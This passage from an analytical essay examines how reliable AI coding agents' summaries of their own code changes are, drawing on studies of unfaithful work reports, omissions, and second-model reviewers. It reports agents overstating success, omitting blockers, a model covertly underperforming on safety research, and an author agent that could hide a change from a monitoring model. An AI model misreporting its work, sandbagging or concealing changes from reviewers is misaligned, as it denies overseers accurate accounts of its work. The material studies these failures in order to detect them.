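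The rates aren't directly comparable, and ORION's would probably be lower in ordinary use, because half of its benchmark consisted of pull requests with known bugs. Still, they are high enough that a reviewer shouldn't skip reading the code because of a clean result.

A clean result also depends on how good the tool is. In Pradel's original evaluation, Testora found differences in 100 of 525 pull requests and in none of the 160 from keras. Hu and colleagues later reran it with a newer model on 439 pull requests from the same collection, and it found differences in 251. The two evaluations didn't apply exactly the same rules, but the newer model probably explains much of the increase, which would mean that many of the earlier clean results reflected the limits of the tests.

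If 1,000 orders drawn at random from the shop's real orders all give matching prices, the shop can be 95% confident that the versions differ on fewer than about 0.3% of such orders. This helps the shop judge how many customers a change might affect, but it can't rule out a rare and costly failure. Tests chosen by a model may be much better at finding a changed boundary, but they don't support the same calculation because they aren't a random sample.

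A missing result can also look like a clean one. SemaDiff couldn't complete its analysis for seven of the 183 commits. ORION classifies a pull request as clean if all its tests fail for technical reasons, although it flags it for a person to check. Testora's filters excluded 749 of 1,274 pull requests before testing began, including changes to tests and settings, even though such changes can matter a great deal. Giving all of these the same green check mark as a thorough comparison would mislead reviewers.

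A more useful display would list the inputs, who or what chose them, and which changed lines they caused to run. For the discount change, it might show that both versions gave the same price for orders of 50, 99, 101 and 200. A reviewer who saw that list next to the diff could notice that nobody had tested an order of 100.

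## What model-written summaries get wrong and leave out

Running both versions of a program shows what happens on particular inputs, but reviewers also want to know what the change was for, what the agent checked and what it left unfinished. They usually learn this from a work report, the agent's own account of what it did, such as a pull request description or the summary at the end of a session. Someone who hands over a task and comes back an hour later may read nothing else before accepting the work.

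### False claims, vague claims and omissions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a false claim an agent made about a database. A developer had complained that some tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did, so the agent's edit didn't create any tables.

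A true claim can also be too vague to use. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent wrote two test scripts. One imitated `psql`, a program for typing commands into a database, and recorded the settings it received. The other opened Django's database shell with and without a password. The agent's report mentioned a test with a fake `psql` but didn't identify the two scripts or explain what each one did, so a reader wouldn't know enough to judge the testing.

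In another Django task from the same study, the agent found a risk while analyzing the code but never conveyed it in its reports. On sites with certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out.

An agent's summary of the discount change could be false, vague or incomplete. "No behavior change" is false. "Adjusted the discount condition while moving it" is true but too vague to show which orders are affected. "Moved the discount rule into a helper function" is also true but omits the new price at 100. Omissions are probably the hardest to deal with, because a reviewer can test a false claim or ask about a vague one, but has no reason to ask about something the summary leaves out.

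### Why omissions are harder to check

A summary is faithful if the code and the record of the work support every claim in it, and complete if it leaves out nothing that would change the reviewer's decision.

A person or program can check whether a report is faithful by splitting it into claims and looking for evidence on each one. Yang and colleagues accept a claim only if the record supports it for the conditions and code version the claim describes. They call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it clearly goes beyond the record. A missing test alone doesn't make a claim unfaithful, and they leave a claim unresolved if the evidence is unavailable.

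These rules still require some judgment. One agent reported that an installation command had created a particular file. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. People could reasonably disagree, but only about one sentence and a few lines of evidence.

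Someone checking a summary for omissions has no list of claims to work through. The record of an hour's work may contain thousands of facts, and a good report leaves most of them out. To judge whether it left out the right ones, the checker has to know what the reader is deciding and what the reader already knows. In a task on pytest, a Python testing tool, Xu and colleagues found that an agent had temporarily undone its own edits to compare results with the old code. The command crashed before any tests ran, and the agent restored its edits from a backup and tried again. Its reports gave only the eventual results. Someone approving the final code probably doesn't need the other details, but someone deciding whether to let the agent work unattended might want them.

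Efforts to make reports more faithful can also make them less complete, since even an empty report contains no false claims. In one case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, including a chart button for which it had only imported the code. Deleting the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the tooltips the agent did add. Training that rewarded agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. Yang and colleagues propose testing whether a scoring method, given an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same work, scores the accurate one highest.

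### Altering code and summarizing it again

Software testers sometimes put small deliberate faults, called mutations, into a program to see whether its tests detect them. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, apply the same idea to summaries. They ask a model to explain a piece of code in plain English, change the code, and ask again in a fresh session. A person then compares the two summaries and tries to identify the change.

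One of their examples uses a heap, a data structure that here keeps its smallest element in first position:

```diff
 def get_min(self):
     if not self.heap:
         return None
-    return self.heap[0]
+    return self.heap[-1]
```

In Python, position 0 is the first element and position -1 is the last, so the altered function returns the last element, which usually isn't the smallest. GPT-4 wrote the same description for both versions, saying that the method returns the smallest element in the heap.

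The main comparison used 50 Python programs written by people, with three alterations to each. The table gives the share of alterations that the summaries revealed.

| What was altered | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements removed, repeated or moved | 46% | 76% |
| Operators | 44% | 88% |
| Values | 58% | 92% |
| All 150 alterations | 49.3% | 85.3% |

The mistake in the discount code is an altered operator, so by this measure a GPT-5.2 summary would have a good chance of revealing it. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4, but the test programs were mostly single functions. In an earlier experiment with 12 programs that GPT-4 had helped to write, its summaries revealed 76.5% of alterations to single functions but only 17.3% of those to larger programs that run several tasks at once. Khatib and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment with GPT-5.2.

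Some summaries missed an alteration without being false, because they were too general to include the altered detail. In one program, a function that should have returned a position returned nothing, and neither summary mentioned the return value. Other summaries described what the code was evidently supposed to do. A hash table, for example, normally measures how full it is by dividing its size by its capacity. When Khatib and colleagues changed the division to a multiplication, GPT-4 still described a division.

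Text inside the code can mislead a model in the same way. One altered program printed customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 reported that it printed wallet balances. This is a concern for agent-written code because it often has tidy names and comments. If the agent had put the comment "10% off orders of 100 or more" above the new discount function, a model might well repeat the comment and miss that the code uses `>` rather than `>=`.

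When GPT-5.2's summaries revealed the alteration, more than 48% of the time they also indicated that something was wrong, with words like "bug" or "will crash". Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model may be detecting departures from familiar algorithms. The shop's discount isn't a standard algorithm, and both `>` and `>=` are sensible rules, so a model would be less likely to detect the mistake there.

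The newest model Khatib and colleagues tested was GPT-5.2. They found the same kinds of failure in a small check on Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2, and they would probably do better on single functions, given how much the rate rose between the two models in the study. But an improvement on short functions may not carry over to an 800-line pull request.

The task also differs from describing a pull request, because the model was given one version of the code at a time, with no hint that anything had changed. A model summarizing a diff is given the old and new code together, which should make a changed operator easier to spot. But an agent describing its own change also has the intended behavior in its context, and may describe that instead of what the code does.

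### Comparing descriptions with diffs

The simplest way to check the descriptions of thousands of real pull requests is to measure how similar each one is to its diff. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, did this for 24,014 merged pull requests from agents and 5,081 from people. They used two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related content. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agents' descriptions scored slightly higher on average than people's, at 0.936 against 0.929 with one model and 0.825 against 0.782 with the other.

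These scores show that agents' descriptions are about the right subject, but they are little evidence that the descriptions are true. "Orders of 100 still get the discount" and "orders of 100 no longer get the discount" share nearly all their words and would probably score about the same against the discount diff.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for more specific signs of a mismatch in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. Their score combines three signals:

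score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope signal compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type signal checks, for example, whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. The task-type signal checks whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues flagged the 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61.

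They also read 974 pull requests, including the flagged ones, and classified the 432 whose descriptions didn't fully match the code. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was describing changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% understated how much had changed, and 18.8% had placeholder or incomplete text.

Some of these errors wouldn't mislead reviewers. GitHub Copilot had the highest rate of flagged pull requests (8.7%), mostly for claiming changes it hadn't made, but projects accepted only 3.4% of the flagged ones. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so many of the unmade changes may be plans in drafts that the agent never finished. A description that understates a large change could do more harm, because the change works and the reviewer may not notice the extra parts.

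The score also misses many mismatches. Gong and colleagues tested it on 600 pull requests that two of them had labeled by hand. About a quarter of its warnings were wrong (precision 0.742), and it found only a little over half of the clear mismatches (recall 0.548). Judging by the published rates, the sample contained 42 clear mismatches and the score found 23.

### Checking reports against the record of the work

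Yang and colleagues got a much higher figure by checking individual claims. They drew reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, taking at most one from each randomly chosen session. One team member compared each report with the conversation, the commands the agent had run and the output, and another verified the result. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

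To identify the kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Kind of unfaithful claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed its work to a different branch from the one the pull request used |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line showing only that a code checker had examined 236 files |
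| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | A missing message blamed on a trial mode that does in fact print the message |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one kind. They count only errors that users noticed, and agents may make other kinds that users rarely catch.

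In many of these cases, the agent had done real work and gathered evidence, but the evidence didn't support its claim. The agent in the first example had passed 225 tests before reporting "Done". Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try. An accurate report would have given the test result and added that nobody had tried the plugin with the real program. A reviewer who looks only for signs of testing would accept either report.

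The median case of such a mistake took three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, and some took much longer, counting from the first report to the last work on the problem.

### Why one study found 1.7% and the other 37%

The two figures answer different questions.

| | Gong and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text checked | Pull request title and description | Work report in a conversation with a developer |
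| Evidence used | Size of the change, types of file, type of task | Code, commands, their output and the conversation |
| What counts | The description as a whole clearly doesn't match | At least one claim is unsupported or contradicted |
| How they counted | A formula, tested on hand-labeled cases | People checked the reports |
| Result | 1.7% | 37.24% |

The first study's low recall explains only a small part of the gap. Correcting the 1.7% for precision and recall gives about 2.4%. Even that may be too low, because Gong and colleagues deliberately sampled across the range of scores, so their 600 pull requests weren't typical of the whole collection. In the sample, 19 of the 569 unflagged pull requests were clear mismatches. If those 569 were typical of all unflagged pull requests, the total rate would be about 4.6%. Both estimates are rough, but they are far below 37%.

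What counts as a problem matters much more. Gong and colleagues treated partly matching descriptions as matching when they calculated the 1.7%, while Yang and colleagues counted a report as a problem if it had even one bad claim. The reports Yang's team used to test their detector had nearly six checkable claims on average, and about one claim in five was unfaithful, so a report could easily contain an error even if most of it was right.

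Whether a check catches an error also depends on the evidence it uses. Gong and colleagues' formula would probably not flag a false claim of "refactored, no behavior change", because the change does look like a refactoring and a short description suits a short diff. A person who checked the claim against the code would find the error. A formula based on the diff also can't check a claim such as "all tests pass", which concerns something the agent did rather than something it wrote.

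The populations also differ. Gong and colleagues studied pull requests to open-source GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. SWE-chat contains sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. Yang and colleagues warn against applying the 37.24% to the whole collection or to all coding agents. They left some claims unresolved and may have missed others, so the true rate among the 435 reports could be higher. The 37% is still the more relevant figure for a reviewer deciding whether to accept every sentence in a work report.

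### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to do this checking. It takes the report and the record of the work up to that point, picks out claims, and checks them for the kinds of error listed above. For each claim, it returns a judgment and the supporting evidence. The team compared it with the same model given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

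| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful claims (88.91% for FaithDetector) and faithful claims (97.21%). A reviewer would care more that the detector missed 13% of the unfaithful claims and that about 9% of its warnings were wrong.

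One report described a list as having infinite scrolling, where new items load as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected this error, which the simpler request missed. However, FaithDetector also rejected a claim that the human checkers had accepted, the one about the file created by an installation command.

These results are impressive, but the detector had an advantage because the same team defined the kinds of error, labeled the claims and designed the detector. It may therefore reflect the team's standards, including any mistaken ones. Yang and colleagues also warn that if developers trained agents to satisfy an imperfect detector, the agents might learn to evade it. A detector that checks the claims in a report also can't find what the report left out.

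In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements, with a few example cases to practice on. They then checked each final report against the builder's own records. The records contradicted claims that the work was complete in six of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and three of 19 on agents that the builders had tried to improve. No report that admitted partial failure was contradicted. However, a report can match the records and still be incorrect.

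But far more of the work failed than those nine reports suggest. Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the practice cases but averaged 9.9 on cases the builders hadn't seen. A report that such an agent passed its practice cases would be accurate, but a customer who relied on it would get an agent that mostly didn't work.

### How much of the work a report conveys

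Xu and colleagues tried to measure what reports leave out. Their study, CTXGAP, used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each, a coding agent investigated a problem, fixed it, ran tests and assessed the remaining risks, with a report after each stage. A model then extracted facts from the full record, including the agent's reasoning, and wrote questions about them with reference answers. This produced 4,799 usable questions, such as why a particular attempt had failed. Model readers answered them using different sources and received half credit for partly correct answers.

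| What the reader could see | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The agents themselves scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them the questions. A supervisor could have gotten the information by asking the agents, but would have had to know what to ask.

The 40.7-point gap between the reports and the full record needs careful interpretation, partly because the questions came from the full record and a reader of that record was bound to do well. Reports are also supposed to be selective, and one detailed enough to answer 92.7% of the questions from might take as long to read as the record. The readers were models, and people might score differently.

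The gap remained on questions that seemed relevant to a supervisor's decisions. Xu and colleagues asked two models to pick out such questions from a sample. On the 125 that both picked, readers scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. Because models judged the relevance, this doesn't establish what human supervisors need, but it suggests that the reports leave out more than trivia. The gap also remained when the agent had succeeded. On questions about 30 fixes that passed hidden tests, readers scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the record.

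More information was missing because the reports were vague than because they left things out. Two people examined 195 facts that readers hadn't been able to recover from the reports. They estimated that 55% to 59% of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned in too little detail, and 34% to 42% was about things they didn't mention at all. Adding only a mention of a fact didn't improve readers' scores. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by about 19 points compared with a mention alone, but some improvement was expected because the researchers could see the reference answers when they chose the evidence. A report could therefore score well on a checklist of whether it mentions testing, risks and failures, even if readers could use it to answer few questions about them.

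Reports can improve without getting longer. Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite reports at about the same total length. Scores rose from 67.2% for the original reports in this comparison to 75.5%. Telling the model to concentrate on the kinds of information that reports often lack made no clear further difference. The gain suggests that the original reports used some of their space poorly. An agent simply asked for a better report might not do as well, because the rewriting model worked afterwards from the complete record.

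Longer reports can convey more. In a separate test, adding summaries aimed at commonly missing information raised the average score from 51.2% to 68.6%. But the typical added summary was about 5,700 characters, or roughly two pages, which would be a lot of extra reading per change for a reviewer with dozens of changes waiting.

Reviewers especially need to know when something prevented the agent from doing part of the work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". This result suggests that newer models don't automatically give a fuller account of their own work than older ones, though they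 may well describe code more accurately.

A true report can mislead if it omits a problem the agent ran into. Suppose the shop kept its boundary cases in a separate file that the agent couldn't find. "The discount tests pass" might be true of the tests the agent ran, but the reviewer would assume they included an order of exactly 100.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This remedy is easy and worth copying, though developers who use the models through other tools may have to write their own instructions. It works best for things that someone can name in advance, such as missing files and skipped tests. A general request to mention risks is less dependable. The Django agent that found the password problem had instructions to assess the remaining risks, but its reports still didn't explain when the server error would occur.

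## Whether a second model makes a summary safer

If an agent's own summary is unreliable, a team can have another model write or check it. Many organizations already do something similar. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review their own code, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying flags can catch false alarms but not problems the tool missed, and a second model helps with those only if it notices them.

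### What the two models may share

The model that describes a change is independent of the model that wrote it if mistakes in writing the change don't make mistakes in describing it more likely. Four things can undermine this independence.

An agent that summarizes its work in the session where it wrote the code starts with all the assumptions it made while coding, including how it interpreted the request. A fresh session has to work out what the code does from the beginning, but if it runs the same model, it may still interpret an unclear request the same way and overlook the same kinds of detail. Even models from different companies have learned from much of the same public code and text, so they can share misconceptions. A model may also describe any change too favorably, whoever wrote it, if its training rewarded getting changes accepted.

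If the agent in the discount example misread the rule as "10% off orders over 100", the same mistake would produce both the bug and the summary that hides it. A second model that sees only the new code and this summary would have no information that contradicts either. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues more generally that, without an outside specification, an AI reviewer checks the code against itself. For a refactoring, the old code can serve as the outside reference, so the describer should always get both versions, but a new feature has no old version to compare.

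Different models can also arrive at the same misunderstanding separately. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programs that people had written separately tended to fail on the same inputs. Five agent systems, using models from several companies, wrote programs from the original specification, a missile-launch decision rule. Of these programs, 48 passed a first screening, and the researchers ran them on a million random inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

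Many of the faulty programs should have computed the smallest circle that encloses three points, but instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points lie nearly in a line. A model that confuses the two circles could write this bug and then report that the code checks whether the points fit inside a circle of the given radius. A second model with the same confusion would approve both the code and the report.

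### The arithmetic of two summaries

Suppose each of two summarizers misses an important change with probability m. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same changes. The probability that both miss a change is

m² + r·m(1 − m).

The first term is the probability under independence. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which is r times the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability m. With m = 0.1, the formula gives:

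| Correlation r | Both miss the change | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At r = 0.5, a second summary still prevents nearly half of the misses, which could easily justify its cost. But a team that assumed independence would expect both summaries to miss one important change in 100, when they actually miss more than five. Ron and colleagues' results also show that redundancy can be useful without independence. When they let three programs vote on each answer, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131.

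The formula assumes that the human reviewer reads both summaries and acts on a warning in either one. It also leaves out false alarms, which a second summary usually adds. The 10% is an illustration, since measured error rates vary widely with the task. Few teams could calculate their own figures, because only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organizations track defects that reach production.

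### How alike models' mistakes are

There is good evidence that r is well above zero for many tasks, and some evidence that it rises as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the comparison subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

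κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. In a separate experiment, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. These models are now old, and κ isn't the same quantity as r.

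A newer study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), measured r directly. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Pairing models from different companies made little difference. Across six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

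Pairing a leading model with a much weaker one lowered the correlation to 0.07. However, the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time, compared with about one time in nine for the leading ones. With these error rates, the general version of the formula gives about a 5% chance that both models are wrong at once, whether the second model is strong or weak. The weak one would also raise many more false alarms.

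Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of statements relate, such as whether one follows from the other. In the main test, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

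None of these tasks involved code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests less often than programs from one model did, but far more often than they would by chance. The overlap was larger for edge cases, such as inputs at the limit of the permitted range. The mistake in the discount code affects this kind of input.

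An r of about 0.5 is therefore plausible for two strong models, but nobody has measured it for summaries of code changes. It might be lower there, because a model given both versions of the code can compare the old operator with the new one without having to work out the right answer.

### Whether models go easy on their own code

A model may also see a possible problem in its own work and judge it too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real programming issues and rate how likely each was to be correct, then used the projects' tests to determine which patches worked. They evaluated the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one.

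| When the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| In the next turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the patch | 0.89 |

The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty patches. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 when another model had written the patch but the conversation was laid out as if the rater had written it. A company that tests its AI reviewer only on other models' code could miss the problem. The problem is easy to fix, since a fresh conversation was enough to restore the rating accuracy.

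*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no such leniency in a different task. Models wrote short texts under instructions that a program could check, such as using only capital letters. When a text broke an instruction, Guey and Bougault offered the model an edit that the program had confirmed would fix it. Models rejected 15.3% of these edits to their own texts, while other models, shown the same texts in fresh conversations, rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) could easily be chance.

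The test had only 85 texts and used mid-tier models, some much stricter than others when judging another model's text. Still, the two results are compatible. A model has much more room to give the benefit of the doubt when it rates a whole patch than when it responds to a specific correction. If that explains the difference, a team should give the describing model something concrete to respond to, such as the fact that an order of 100 used to cost 90 and now costs 100.

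There is also direct evidence that models can find faults in their own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a solver had proved to have security vulnerabilities, and identified 70 of them (78.7%) as vulnerable. A reviewer that called every program vulnerable would score 100%, so this figure means little without a false-alarm rate. But it does suggest that models can sometimes recognize faults they failed to avoid while writing.

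### Experiments with a second reviewer

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared two reviews by one model with one review from each of two models. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts under review. Each contained five planted errors. Every review in the table ran in a fresh session without the original request.

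| Reviews | Planted errors matched, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair did much better than two reviews by the author's model, but a single review by GPT-5.4 matched as many errors as those two reviews together. The gain may therefore come from adding a better reviewer, whether or not it was a different model from the author. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 items with complete data. The mixed pair matched 82 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The counts in the table give a correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' misses.

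The records behind these numbers are weak. Song audited them and found no raw model output for any of the reviews by the author's model. One run had to be excluded from the table because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The program that matched findings to planted errors could credit a finding that named the right line but described something else. It may also have favored GPT-5.4, because the answer key was in Korean and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English.

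For code alone, the model that wrote the code scored slightly higher when reviewing it in a fresh session than GPT-5.4 did, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms, but Song didn't test whether the difference was significant. The experiment also can't show what happens when the writing and reviewing models share a misunderstanding, because the errors were inserted deliberately.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that the reviewer's ability matters. In the study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

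| Author | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working method with a new one that failed. Codex did better with its own programs, fixing 21 and breaking six. So a second look can help a lot even when it comes from the same model, and using a different model can make things worse. A model that only writes a summary can't break the code, but a weak one could still lead a reviewer to distrust an accurate description.

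A second model may also catch more faults because it is stricter, rather than because it is more independent. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested AI reviewers on programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that had passed the visible tests. Of these programs, 110 failed hidden tests. Across eight readings, a GPT-5.6 model raised a blocking objection to 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of a sample of correct ones. A stronger Claude model did so for 3.6% and 3.3%. But when every comment counted as a warning, the Claude reviewer caught 59.1% of the faulty programs, compared with 34.5% for GPT-5.6, and also flagged more correct ones. The Claude reviewer's settings made its eight readings nearly identical, so repetition helped it less.

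Three groups of models all failed to flag 57 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that the faults in 44 of them depended on behavior the task description didn't specify. In those cases, another model could only have guessed what the hidden tests required.

A fresh session of the strongest available model currently looks like the safest first choice for a second summarizer. A model from another company is worth adding if it is about as capable.

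### When the author isn't neutral

The calculation with m and r treats misses as accidents. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. If an author has a reason to hide part of a change, the average miss rate can be badly misleading, because the author can choose the change that the describer is most likely to miss.

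Such an author could leave the changed operator out of its summary, write a comment that describes the old rule, and test only orders of 50 and 200. A second model that relied on this material would get a consistent but false account. The risk is probably greatest when the second model is a copy of the author, because the author could predict what the copy would overlook, and the copy might have the same reason to hide the change. Another company's model is harder to predict, but it could still miss the change because of the correlated errors described above.

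One of Dong's experiments suggests how a second model can still help. In 25 cases, Dong wrote the same wrong result into a results file, a log and a report. A program that checked whether the numbers agreed flagged none of them, because they did agree. An AI reviewer flagged 23 and gave a sound reason for 21 of those, usually after working out the right answer from the code. The files were small, and many real changes would be too large to check by hand calculation. The AI reviewer also flagged 12 of 74 items that were meant to be correct, although eight of those flags pointed to real defects in how Dong had built the items.

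The reviewer in this experiment succeeded by going back to the code and recalculating the result. A second model describing a pull request should likewise get both versions of the code and the person's original request. Before it reads the agent's summary, it should run both versions on inputs it chooses itself. It would then have a good chance of finding the new price at 100, even if the agent had tried to hide it.

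## How aids change what reviewers look at and accept

A second model can make a summary more accurate, but a person still has to read it and decide whether to approve the change. What people read first can affect where they look in the code. Newman and colleagues asked developers how they respond to AI-generated review comments. The most common answer, given by 89%, was that they check whether the comments are valid, and 57% said they use them to understand the change or decide where to look. Checking the comments protects reviewers from false ones, but reviewers who use them as a guide may miss something the comments leave out.

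Reviewers have good reasons to accept help from review aids. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-written code, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and anchoring

Over-reliance means trusting an aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means failing to use it when it is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, measures under-reliance by how often people still answer wrongly when the assistant is right. For over-reliance, it takes the cases where the assistant is wrong and compares people's error rates with and without it. The comparison is necessary because some people would have made the same mistake on their own.

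A reviewer who approves the discount change because of the summary's claim of "no behavior change" is over-relying on the summary. A reviewer who dismissed a correct warning from the aid about orders of exactly 100 would be under-relying on it.

Anchoring is the influence of information seen first on where a reviewer looks and what they conclude. It can do harm even if every statement in the aid is true. After reading "moved the discount rule into a helper function", a reviewer might check that the rule moved and that `checkout` calls it, but never compare the two operators.

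Suppose that reviewers working alone find a share u of the serious faults. An aid points out a share c, all of which the reviewers accept, and they find a share b of the rest. With the aid, they find

c + (1 − c)b.

If u is 50% and c is 40%, the aid makes review worse when b is below about 17%. An aid that points out more faults than people find alone can't lower the total found, even if reviewers look no further and contribute only their approval.

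### Twenty-nine developers with GPT-4's comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran the main controlled experiment on this question. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs, and 29 professional developers wrote 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews without an aid, a third starting from a GPT-4 review, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote that full review themselves but told participants it was automated.

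| | No aid | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Review time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence (average, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, reviewers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated their severity an average of 1.6 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. For example, GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already clear, but missed a serious bug in which a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

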